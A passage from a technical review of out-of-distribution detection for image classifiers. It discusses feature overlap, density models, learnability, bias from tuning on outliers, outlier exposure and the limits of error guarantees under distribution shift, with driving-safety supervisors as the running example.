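Training on more kinds of images should help, since the network then has to make more distinctions, and it does. When Li and colleagues tested the softmax baseline on ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 83.2% of outliers with ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained on images from across the internet. On Textures, the share fell from 71.0% to 48.0%.

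Despite these gains, the underlying problem remained. Even for ViT-G/14, the largest model tested, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle. Error here is one minus the AUROC, not the share of outliers that a supervisor would miss.

Part of the improvement may come from training on the outliers themselves. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, some had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, and their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed. This helps someone who expects such images, but it is weaker evidence that the networks can detect unforeseen ones.

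A supervisor can also use a representation that the classifier did not learn. Yang and colleagues found that a supervisor using features from DINOv2 missed only 1.09% of outliers from a different domain, such as everyday photographs shown to a satellite-image classifier, but 81.21% of outliers from new classes within the same domain. DINOv2's broad training had produced features that separate different kinds of pictures, but had not isolated the differences between satellite pictures that matter for the task. Further training of DINOv2 on a single domain caused the collapse again. When Yang and colleagues instead used DINOv2 as a teacher during the classifier's training, the share of outliers from other domains that three distance-based scores missed fell by 11 to 13 percentage points.

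Detectors can also use features from a classifier's earlier layers. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that small learned weights suppress features that could help distinguish known classes from unknown ones, and it improved detection by using features from both before and after these weights are applied. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), the last layer was usually the best single layer, but combining several layers helped with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Its method selected layers using only the spread of scores on unlabelled inliers. With one version of CLIP, the average share of outliers accepted fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but on one of the four outlier sets it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Combining layers made little difference for standard supervised transformers, and the best layers varied between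 datasets.

### When overlap does no harm

The argument applies mainly to new-class shift. In a covariate shift, a developer may want the features to overlap. If a pedestrian at night produces the same features as one in daylight, the network gives both the same label. Li and colleagues similarly point out that developers design networks and alter training images so that such changes don't affect the prediction. Using the same predictions to detect the changes conflicts with that aim.

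Under covariate shift, feature overlap does harm when an input's features match those of the wrong class. If fog gives a truck the features of a bridge, the network will misclassify the truck, and neither the features nor the logits will reveal the error.

Features that barely show whether an input is new may still help identify some errors. Yu and colleagues also had the detectors reject the materials with the highest anomaly scores and measured how much this reduced the prediction error. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. Among the shifts that made predictions worse, distance-based and density-based detectors tended to do better where the error had grown more. This gives some support to the weakest form of the hypothesis, which concerns reducing errors, even where the detectors identify outliers only slightly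 better than chance.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A separate density model of the training inputs avoids the classifier's features altogether. But the odds that x is an outlier depend on the density of outliers at x as well as the density of inliers:

odds = [π / (1 − π)] · [p(x | outlier) / p(x | inlier)]

where π is the share of outliers. The training data contain no information about p(x | outlier).

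Li and colleagues illustrate the consequences with single numbers instead of images. The inliers follow a bell curve centered at 0 and the outliers follow one centered at 2, both with variance 1. The density model is a bell curve centered at μ, so its anomaly score increases with distance from μ. At μ = 0 the model matches the inliers exactly, yet it gives an inlier at −2 a higher anomaly score than an outlier at 1.5. If μ moves far to the left, the model describes the inliers very badly, but it now gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores, which is the best possible ranking for these outliers.

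The advantage disappears if the outliers lie elsewhere, as the AUROCs show:

| Outliers | Accurate model (μ = 0) | Model far to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2 | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| Around −2 | 0.855 | 0.079 |
| Half around each | 0.855 | 0.500 |

The example shows that the best score depends on the outliers. The accurate model is still a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about them, so the example does not show that designers should prefer bad density models.

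The same conflict appeared with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis score does, and then gradually replaced the measured covariance with an identity matrix. The model described the inliers increasingly poorly, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also found that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, could often reconstruct texture images accurately without having trained on any. Supervisors such as SMIRK's and SelfOracle could therefore miss some new inputs, because they rely on unfamiliar images being hard to reconstruct.

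Researchers disagree about the main cause of such failures. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that outliers get higher densities than inliers because of errors in the fitted models. Such errors may explain the most dramatic failures on images, but not the bell-curve example, where the model at μ = 0 has no error. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the principled score is the ratio of the inlier and outlier densities. In the example, that ratio ranks the numbers from left to right. But a designer needs a model of the outliers, or a substitute for one, to compute it.

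### When is outlier detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm trained only on inliers can learn to detect outliers. They call outlier detection learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more inliers, approaches the lowest error possible for its family of detectors on every combination of inliers and outliers under consideration. The training data are the same whatever the outliers are, so one detector must be nearly optimal for all the outliers that might accompany those inliers. Fang and colleagues call this condition compatibility and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for learnability when the input space is bounded and the number of possible inlier distributions is finite.

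The condition can fail when inliers and outliers overlap, because the best decision about a shared input depends on how common it is among outliers. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that requirement, and a detector could memorise the training images and accept only exact matches. But this is impractical, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives 256^3,072 possible images. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

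Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that learning to detect outliers can fail even when inliers and outliers don't overlap. If α is the share of outliers, and every accepted outlier and rejected inlier counts as a mistake, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping distributions. With 10% outliers, this limit is 9%, while a supervisor that accepts everything has an error of 10%. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that the problem is learnable whenever the family of detectors is simple enough and a perfect detector exists. In their counterexample, each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. This family is very simple, but a learner cannot tell from a sample of inliers which number to exclude.

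These are worst-case results, and a detector without a worst-case guarantee may still work well on the outliers that occur in practice. Guarantees are also possible under stronger assumptions. If every outlier is more than a known distance g from every possible inlier, a supervisor can accept any input within g of a training example. This amounts to using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and unscaled distances. The supervisor will never accept an outlier, and it will accept a larger share of the inliers as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the inliers also lie in a region of known, limited size, a designer can work out in advance how many examples are enough. Instead of assuming a gap between inliers and outliers, a designer can assume a limit on how sharply the density of either one changes.

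The gap must exist in the space where the supervisor measures distance. A gap may well separate photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, but the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had largely removed it. The designer must also know g beforehand and can't learn it from the training data, because the same inliers could occur with outliers that are far away or very close.

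## How does outlier data bias a supervisor, and can it be kept out?

A designer can collect some outliers and adjust the supervisor to them, because inliers alone don't show what outliers will look like. The supervisor may then learn to detect those particular outliers and appear to perform better than it will on others. The condition that Henriksson and colleagues set in 2019 guards against this.

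Tuning outliers are those that a designer uses to build or adjust a supervisor, and test outliers serve only to measure it. In the following invented example, a designer has to choose between two settings of a supervisor with these AUROCs:

| | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Setting B | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The designer has only foggy images, so they choose A and report an AUROC of 0.99. At night, the AUROC is 0.70. The tuning outliers led the designer to choose the wrong setting for night driving and to report too high an AUROC. A separate test on night images would have corrected the reported AUROC but not the choice of setting. If the designer then switched to B because of that test, the night images would have become tuning outliers too, and 0.88 would no longer be evidence of how B performs in unforeseen conditions.

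### Where outliers influence the design

Outlier data biases a supervisor most directly when it is used to set a score's parameters. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, point out that ODIN's designers chose its temperature and perturbation separately for each outlier set, using some of that set's images. Outliers can influence the layer weights of the full Mahalanobis score and the choice of feature directions in the same way.

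A supervisor without parameters can still pick up a bias through its threshold. Suppose the anomaly scores for each kind of image follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for inliers, 4 for foggy images and 2 for night images. The threshold that best separates equal numbers of inliers and foggy images is 2. It rejects 98% of the foggy images and 2% of the inliers, but only half of the night images. A designer with no outliers might choose to reject 5% of inliers, which puts the threshold at 1.64 and catches 64% of the night images. The AUROC is the same for both thresholds.

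Developers who pick a supervisor because it did well on a public benchmark can also overestimate how well it detects other outliers, even if nobody tunes anything. For example, 40 supervisors might each have an average AUROC of 0.85 over all kinds of outliers, with results on any one outlier set varying by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 40 would then score about 0.915 on average, but its expected AUROC on the next outlier set would still be 0.85. The effect is probably smaller in practice because real supervisors differ in quality and often resemble each other.

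Designing a method involves similar choices. Techapanurak and colleagues wanted a supervisor with no parameters to tune on outliers, so they changed the network's output layer. Each class score became the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for that class, and an image whose largest cosine is low counts as an outlier. To choose details of the design, such as how the network scales the cosines, they compared alternatives on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, which were also one of their outlier test sets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the chosen design had an AUROC of 0.977 on the Tiny ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.899 for a version with an extra layer. Although the method has no parameters to tune, its designers' knowledge of outliers probably influenced it.

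### The proposers' own parameter search

The 2021 study shows how easy it is to break the condition. Henriksson and colleagues tried 168 combinations of settings for ODIN (8 temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes) and 50 for OpenMax, and for each kept the combination with the highest average AUROC. They used the same parameters for all three outlier sets because they wanted a general supervisor. They name no separate tuning outliers, so the average presumably covers the same three sets on which they report their results.

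Averaging over several outlier sets gives some protection. In the invented example, it would have favoured setting B, which averages 0.89 against 0.845 for A. The reported figures for ODIN and OpenMax may still be too high, because they were measured on the same outliers used to choose the parameters.

The effect was probably modest in this case. Even with tuning, ODIN beat the softmax baseline by only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, and it mostly trailed on house numbers. The softmax baseline has no parameters to tune, yet it also fluctuated between snapshots, so a stricter rule about outliers would not remove all of the instability.

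### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test that reveals this bias. It uses a dataset of inliers, a dataset of outliers for tuning and a different dataset of outliers for testing. They repeat the test with every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

In the fog and night example, a designer who tunes and tests on the same condition gets 0.99 for fog and 0.88 for night, an average of 0.935. In the three-dataset test, tuning on fog and testing on night gives 0.70, and the reverse gives 0.90, an average of 0.80. Both approaches use the same supervisor with the same settings.

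Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 tests that each combined three datasets, and compared them with 46 conventional tests that each used two. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of inliers and outliers, so guessing would score 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the outliers used to tune it, the more the conventional test overestimated its accuracy. The most extreme case was a neural network that they trained directly to tell the inliers from one outlier set. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. ODIN did best on the more complex images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

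Every supervisor in the comparison used tuning outliers at least to set its threshold, so these results do not show how well the methods would do without any outliers.

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the test with more outlier sets and measured the AUROC instead, which removes the effect of the threshold. The table shows their results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. "Same" means they chose the score's parameters using images from the test set's own collection, and "other" is the average when they used other collections.

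| Test outliers | Softmax (no tuning) | ODIN, same | ODIN, other | Mahalanobis, same | Mahalanobis, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.774 | 0.916 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.689 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.771 | 0.881 | 0.861 | 0.968 | 0.753 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.784 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.970 | 0.766 |
| Food-101 | 0.844 | 0.908 | 0.839 | 0.671 | 0.627 |

(The caption for the "other" results describes the listed collections as tuning sets. But the softmax values, which involve no tuning, match those reported for the same collections as test sets.)

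When the tuning and test outliers came from the same collection, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax by about 19 percentage points on the first three sets. When they came from different collections, its average was below softmax's on all four sets. Its standard deviation on the first three was 25 to 30 points, so it worked well with some tuning sets and very badly with others. ODIN's performance dropped much less, and it still beat softmax on three of the four sets.

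No single tuning set was best for detecting every kind of outlier. For a Wide ResNet, also trained on CIFAR-100, scene photographs and random noise were among the best tuning outliers for detecting Tiny ImageNet pictures, while images of digits or letters were best for detecting pictures of clothing. A designer who does not know which outliers the network will encounter therefore has no basis for choosing a tuning set.

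The damage also depended on the network and the training data. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on house numbers fell only from 0.993 to 0.986 when the tuning outliers came from a different source. The choice of tuning outliers therefore doesn't always affect the score much, but a designer can only find out whether it does by testing the score on further outliers.

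### Flaws in the outlier sets

Outlier sets can also mislead because of how researchers prepared them. Techapanurak and colleagues found a black frame, two pixels wide, around the cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN pictures that ODIN's designers distribute and many later studies use. A supervisor can detect the frame instead of anything unfamiliar in the picture. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, removing the frame from the Tiny ImageNet pictures lowered ODIN's AUROC from 0.945 to 0.885. The cosine method's AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.973.

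Overlapping classes, such as those Tiny ImageNet shares with CIFAR-10, have the opposite effect and make a supervisor look worse than it is. In their second 2019 paper, Henriksson and colleagues left out a metric that required complete detection of outliers, because they thought it unreasonable to expect full separation.

Even a small overlap can greatly affect strict metrics. Suppose 10% of the outlier set is ordinary pictures of known classes, with the same distribution of anomaly scores as the inliers. A supervisor that ranks every real outlier above every inlier then has an AUROC of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. To reject 95% of the outlier set, it has to reject half of the ordinary pictures, and therefore half of the inliers. Without the overlap, it would not need to reject any inliers.

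The 2021 results on Tiny ImageNet are similar. The most accurate networks had fairly high AUROCs, but rejecting 95% of the outliers meant rejecting 46% to 72% of the inliers. Henriksson and colleagues attributed this to the shared classes, which plausibly explain part of the effect, though the supervisors surely also missed some genuine outliers.

Tuning a supervisor on an outlier set that shares classes with the training data does more harm than testing on one. It favors settings that reject ordinary cats and trucks because of how the outlier images were cropped or resized. Shafaei and colleagues recommend using datasets with no labels in common.

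### Tuning on classes held out of training

A designer could also make tuning outliers from the training set itself. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, began by tuning several recent detectors on different outlier sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The results varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. They then proposed a procedure that needs only the network's training data:

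1. Remove some randomly chosen classes from the training set and train a copy of the network on the rest.
2. Treat images of the removed classes as outliers and images of the remaining classes as inliers.
3. Repeat this with other random choices, and search for the parameters with the best average AUROC over all the copies.
4. Do the same for different numbers of removed classes, and choose among the resulting parameters using freshly drawn samples.
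5. Apply the chosen parameters to the original network, which has trained on every class.

For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues held out one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they trained 50 extra networks. They compared tuning on the held-out classes with tuning on random noise and on adversarial images. The table shows how often the held-out classes gave the highest AUROC of the three, counted from the reported figures. VRA and PLF, like ReAct and ASH, reshape the network's features before scoring them.

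| Score | Parameters | CIFAR (12 tests) | ImageNet (15 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The procedure helped most with PLF, which has the most parameters and so the most room to adapt to the wrong outliers. When PLF supervised a CIFAR-100 network and had to detect handwritten digits, its AUROC was 0.518 after tuning on noise, 0.766 after tuning on adversarial images and 0.787 after tuning on held-out classes. With ASH the procedure brought no gain on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour score won all six CIFAR-10 tests, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point each time. (Mondal and colleagues write that PLF won all five tests with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but their figures show three.)

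They also compared held-out classes with the tuning outliers that OpenOOD supplies, and neither was consistently better. For PLF on the full ImageNet collection, using held-out classes instead of the supplied outliers raised the average AUROC from 0.768 to 0.781 on outliers that resemble the training images, but lowered it from 0.953 to 0.919 on less similar ones. This makes sense because a removed ImageNet class comes from the same collection as the remaining classes, so it prepares the supervisor mainly for similar outliers. The comparison may also favour the supplied outliers, since they come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also provide test outliers.

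Tuning on held-out classes satisfies the 2019 condition, because no outside images enter the supervisor. The designer still has to assume that future outliers will resemble the removed classes in the ways that matter for tuning. That may be reasonable for new kinds of vehicle, but fog or a dirty lens changes an image in a different way than a new class does. Training the many extra networks also takes a lot of computation. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers and warn that the amount of computation could be a problem for segmentation, which the 2023 driving study used, and for large language models.

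### Training the network on outliers

Outliers have the most influence when the network itself learns from them. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) includes an experiment in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, learned to classify CIFAR-10 and, at the same time, to give all classes equal probabilities for pictures of house numbers. The table shows the AUROC of the softmax baseline with and without this extra training.

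| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Trained on house numbers as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.710 | 0.999 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.592 | 0.521 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.563 | 0.515 |
| Random noise | 0.496 | 0.135 |

Detection of house numbers became almost perfect, but detection of everything else got worse. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (76.6% and 76.2%), so a designer who checked only that accuracy and the detection of house numbers would have missed the decline.

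Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got much better results by training on a wide variety of outliers. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x')]

Here x is a training image with correct label y, x' is a training outlier, and K is the number of classes. The first term falls as the probability of the correct label rises. The term in brackets is a penalty that is lowest when all K classes get the same probability for the outlier. With ten classes, the penalty is 2.30 if every class gets 0.1, and 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. λ is the penalty's weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 0.5 for images.

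The researchers used separate outliers for training, choosing λ and testing. For networks that classify the small CIFAR images, they took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection from the web, and removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For the CIFAR-10 network, the softmax baseline's average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 over several outlier sets not used in training. To detect 95% of the test outliers, the supervisor had to reject 34.9% of the inliers before the extra training and 9.5% after it. For a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.649 to 0.922.

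Outlier exposure improved detection even of outliers quite unlike the ones used for training. A network trained to classify house numbers, using natural photographs as outliers, also became better at detecting emojis and letters. Outlier exposure also helped density models. One trained on CIFAR-10 ranked house numbers as less anomalous than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.158. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.758.

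The variety of the training outliers seems to explain much of the difference from the AlexNet experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when its only training outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When they used training images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and did not improve at detecting new kinds of outliers. Giving more weight to difficult outliers helped with the hardest ones but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise, so even with varied outliers, the designer must choose which kinds to prioritise.

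Even a varied set of outliers may not suit a particular task. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the technique can fail when normal data are very diverse or when the anomalies are subtle. Random photographs, for example, were not very informative training outliers for finding defects in manufactured objects. Street scenes are diverse, and a small object on the road can be a subtle anomaly, so a carmaker should not expect web photographs to help as much as they did with CIFAR-10.

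Outlier exposure can also make the network itself less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ so that accuracy on familiar images hardly changed, but Li and colleagues found that the technique lowered accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift. This is probably because the penalty trains the network to lower its confidence on unusual images, including those of known classes, such as a pedestrian in fog. A higher AUROC on new classes could therefore come with more errors on known ones, and a test on familiar images would not detect those errors.

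### When to use known hazards

Outlier exposure breaks the 2019 condition if "the outlier set" means outliers of any kind, but not if it means only the images used for testing and the designer trains on other outliers. On either reading, the technique's success would not confirm the hypothesis, because the hypothesis attributes the reduction in errors to the training set and the network's characteristics, and outlier exposure adds a third source of information.

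Defenders of training a supervisor on outlier data can reply that safety matters more than a clean test of the hypothesis. A carmaker that has pictures of fog, snow and low sun would find it hard to justify keeping them from its supervisor. The process in ISO 21448 is supposed to turn unknown hazards into known ones, and it would be odd to ignore the hazards it finds. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a designer can add a class for known kinds of outliers, but objected that nobody can train on all possible unknowns, so a supervisor also needs a way to handle the rest.

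This is a good argument for using known outliers, provided that the test outliers are separate from those used in training and the claims cover only the hazards tested. The test images should come from different drives, preferably in different places, because two frames from the same foggy drive are nearly identical. The designer can then say how well the supervisor detects fog of that kind, but not how well it detects unfamiliar conditions in general.

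Borg and colleagues came close to this with SMIRK by tuning on cylinders and keeping cubes and pyramids for verification. The results are good evidence about simple geometric shapes in that simulator, but they are weak evidence about objects like a deer or a plastic bag.

A designer can learn something about unforeseen hazards by tuning a supervisor on some kinds of outlier and testing it on another, such as tuning on fog and snow and testing at night, and then rotating which kinds are used for each, as Shafaei and colleagues did. The spread of the results gives a rough idea of how much performance depends on having seen the right hazard beforehand. It may understate that dependence, because somebody thought of every kind of outlier in the rotation.

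If images from a covariate shift such as fog have labels, the developer may do better to add them to the network's own training set than to tune a supervisor with them. The network may then classify foggy scenes correctly, whereas a supervisor tuned to detect fog would reject them.

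## Can any guarantee hold without labels from the new conditions?

Better features and more varied tuning outliers may help a supervisor reduce errors, but they can't by themselves produce an upper bound on them. The designer doesn't have the correct labels for the new conditions, and very different labels can fit everything the designer can observe.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a network correctly classifies every input that resembles its training data, but 30% of the inputs in the new conditions fall in a region A that contains no training data. The network might be right everywhere in A, or the correct labels there might all differ from its predictions. The training examples, their labels, the network's weights and the new inputs are the same in both cases.

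Every feature, logit and anomaly score is then also the same in both worlds, because the network computes them from the input and its weights, not from the correct label. Any procedure that turns this information into an error bound must therefore give the same bound in both worlds. The true error rate is 0% in the lucky world and 30% in the unlucky one, so a bound that holds in both must be at least 30%. Randomizing the procedure doesn't help, because a bound that holds with 95% probability in the unlucky world is also at least 30% with 95% probability in the lucky world. Any single estimate of the error rate is also off by at least 15 percentage points in one of the worlds.

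A supervisor can prevent the errors by rejecting everything in A. This lowers coverage by 30 percentage points, and in the lucky world all of those rejections are unnecessary. If the supervisor accepts a third of A, those accepted predictions could all be wrong, which would mean errors on 10% of all inputs. The supervisor also has to recognise A, and it may fail if the features there overlap with familiar ones.

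Assuming covariate shift does not rule out either world. The training data contain no examples from A, so they are consistent with any labelling rule there. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example with closely spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all of class 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points, all of class 1. One rule can assign all these labels, so covariate shift holds. Any interval also contains nearly equal shares of the training and new inputs. But a classifier that has learned to answer 0 everywhere gets every new input wrong.

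They prove that this can happen to any method that learns from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. Even if covariate shift holds and the two sets of inputs are very close by a standard measure, there is some labelling rule for which the method has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

Real labels are rarely that unfavorable to the network. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that errors under distribution shift can't be bounded without assumptions, but argue that the true labels are never the worst possible ones for a given network, because accuracy in new conditions would then be exactly 0%. This is a good reason to consider such unfavorable labels improbable, but it doesn't establish how improbable they are, and a safety case would need some evidence for that.

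### More unlabelled data does not help

A fleet of cars could collect millions of images in the new conditions. The images would show very precisely how many inputs fall in A, but not the correct labels for those inputs.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for classifiers that output a set of possible classes instead of a single one. For every class, the set must include the correct label for at least a fraction 1 − α of that class's inputs. A classifier can always meet this requirement by listing every class, so the question is how small the sets can be.

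Their proof also compares two worlds with identical training data and identical new inputs. In one, every input in region A belongs to a class c, and in the other, none does. Suppose A again holds 30% of the new inputs, another 10% belong to c in both worlds, and α is 10%. In the first world, three quarters of c's inputs lie in A, so to include c for 90% of its inputs, the classifier must list it for at least about 87% of the inputs in A. Because the data are identical, it does the same in the second world, where c is wrong for every input in A. Its sets there average at least 0.26 unnecessary labels per input, and unlimited unlabelled data would not reduce that figure.

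The theorem is about prediction sets rather than error rates, and it describes a worst case. Han and colleagues also set thresholds from labelled source data and tested them on several real shifts, aiming for prediction sets that included the correct label for 90% of inputs. The sets included it for 98.1% when a classifier moved from clip art to photographs of the same objects, but for only 50.1% when an action-recognition system moved to a different collection of recordings. For one class of photographs, however, the sets included the correct label only 19.2% of the time. The source thresholds did not indicate beforehand which result to expect.

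A modest number of labels from the new conditions can provide a guarantee. If someone labels 300 randomly chosen new inputs and the network has classified them all correctly, its error rate in those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. Guarantees for each class need more labels. With 60 classes, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 labelled examples of every class to set a useful threshold for all of them at 90% with 95% confidence.

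### Limiting how much the inputs can change

Without new labels, a guarantee has to come from an assumption that links the new conditions to the old ones. One such assumption is that only the frequencies of the known classes change, while the images within each class stay as they were. The error rate for each class then stays the same, and the overall error rate can't exceed that of the worst class. If a network misclassifies 1% of cars, 2% of lorries and 8% of motorcycles, its error rate is at most 8% in any mixture of the three. This guarantee would not cover fog, which changes the images themselves.

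For covariate shift, the useful assumption is a limit on the density ratio:

r(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

A ratio of 5 means that inputs like x are five times as common in the new conditions as in training. Let e(x) be the chance that the network is wrong on input x. Covariate shift leaves e(x) unchanged, so if the ratio is at most w everywhere,

new error = ∫ e(x) p_new(x) dx ≤ w · ∫ e(x) p_train(x) dx = w · training-distribution error

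If the error rate on the training distribution is 2% and w = 5, the new error rate is at most 10%. In the two-world example, the ratio is infinite in A, so the formula gives no bound.

No better bound is possible from w and the training-distribution error alone. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues, with specific numbers added here, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Each classifier answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best one has its threshold at 0.7 and is wrong only above 0.9, on 10% of the training inputs. If all new inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, they are ten times as dense there as the training inputs were, and the error rate is 10 × 10% = 100%.

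The same example shows that a designer cannot check for covariate shift without labels from the new conditions. Suppose the inputs are as before, but the correct label for the new inputs has changed to 0. The classifier with its threshold at 0.7 is now right every time. A designer who gave more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs would choose to answer 1 everywhere, expecting no errors, and would get every new input wrong.

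Multiplying by w also magnifies any error in the measured error rate. If the 2% comes from 20 errors on 1,000 held-out images, its 95% upper limit is about 2.9%, and with w = 5 the bound rises from 10% to about 14%. For images, w can easily become very large. If ten independent properties of an image each have a ratio of up to 1.5, the combined ratio can reach 1.5^10, or about 58. With an error rate of 2%, that puts the bound above 100%.

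### A bound for accepted predictions

A supervisor makes it possible to relax the assumption, because the ratio needs a limit only where the supervisor accepts. Suppose it rejects every input with r(x) > w. Integrating over the accepted inputs alone gives

P_new(accepted and wrong) ≤ w · P_train(accepted and wrong)

If wrong accepted predictions make up 0.5% of all training-like inputs and w = 5, they make up at most 2.5% of all new inputs. Dividing 2.5% by the new coverage, which a designer can measure without labels, gives the bound on risk. The bound is 5% if the supervisor accepts half of the new inputs and 25% if it accepts a tenth. It also holds when there are new classes, provided their inputs never look exactly like training inputs. Their ratio is then infinite, so this ideal supervisor rejects them all.

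This version of the bound comes closest to what the 2019 hypothesis would need, but it does not guarantee that the supervisor will accept many inputs. PQ learning, a theoretical approach, has the same limitation. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it, the learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and must make few errors on the new inputs while rejecting few training-like ones. The approach assumes nothing about how the two input distributions are related, but it may reject almost everything in the new conditions.

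Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, require a minimum coverage as well as a maximum risk. Their procedure checks the risk on labelled training-like data and the coverage on unlabelled new inputs, and issues a certificate only if it can confirm both. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when given the exact density ratios and only 8 when it had to estimate them, and none of these certificates was wrong. The researchers also prove that no amount of data can make up for knowing only an upper limit on the ratio instead of the ratio itself. When they tested the procedure on a real change, from one collection of reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) to another based on news articles (NewsQA), it did not issue a certificate.

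### Why an anomaly score is not a density ratio

Many supervisors reject inputs that are rare in the training data or far from it. This test depends only on the denominator of the ratio, which is how common such inputs were in training. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows a tunnel. If tunnels are equally rare in the new conditions, the ratio is 1 and the old error rate for tunnels gets the same weight as before. If a tenth of the new images show tunnels, the ratio is 100 and that error rate gets 100 times the weight. A given tunnel image has the same anomaly score in both cases.

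High density doesn't guarantee a low ratio either. A taxi may spend all day at one airport that looks like many places in its training set. No single image is unusual, but if such views made up one training image in 10,000, their average ratio is 10,000. If the network misreads a sign there, an error that hardly affected its test results would recur all day.

The information Henriksson and colleagues allow a supervisor doesn't include how common similar inputs are in the new conditions. So even under covariate shift, the hypothesis can't yield this kind of bound without inputs collected in the new conditions or a limit on the ratio from another source.

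A designer who has unlabelled inputs from the new conditions can estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a 0.8 probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If it can distinguish the two sets perfectly, the estimate for new images is infinite, which may well happen with detailed images from different countries or cameras.

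Estimating the ratio from the network's features is easier, because there are far fewer features than pixels. The ratio for a set of features is the average ratio of the inputs that share them, so it never exceeds the largest ratio among those inputs. But the bound now requires that the chance of an error for given features stays the same, which covariate shift in the images does not ensure. It does stay the same if all inputs with the same features follow the same label rule.

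Suppose a network gives dogs and trucks the same features and calls both "truck". If the training data contain only trucks, the training error rate for those features is zero. In the new conditions, the features are just as common, so the ratio is 1 and the bound is 1 × 0 = 0%. But half of the images that produce those features now show dogs, so the true error rate for these images is 50%.

### Weighted conformal prediction

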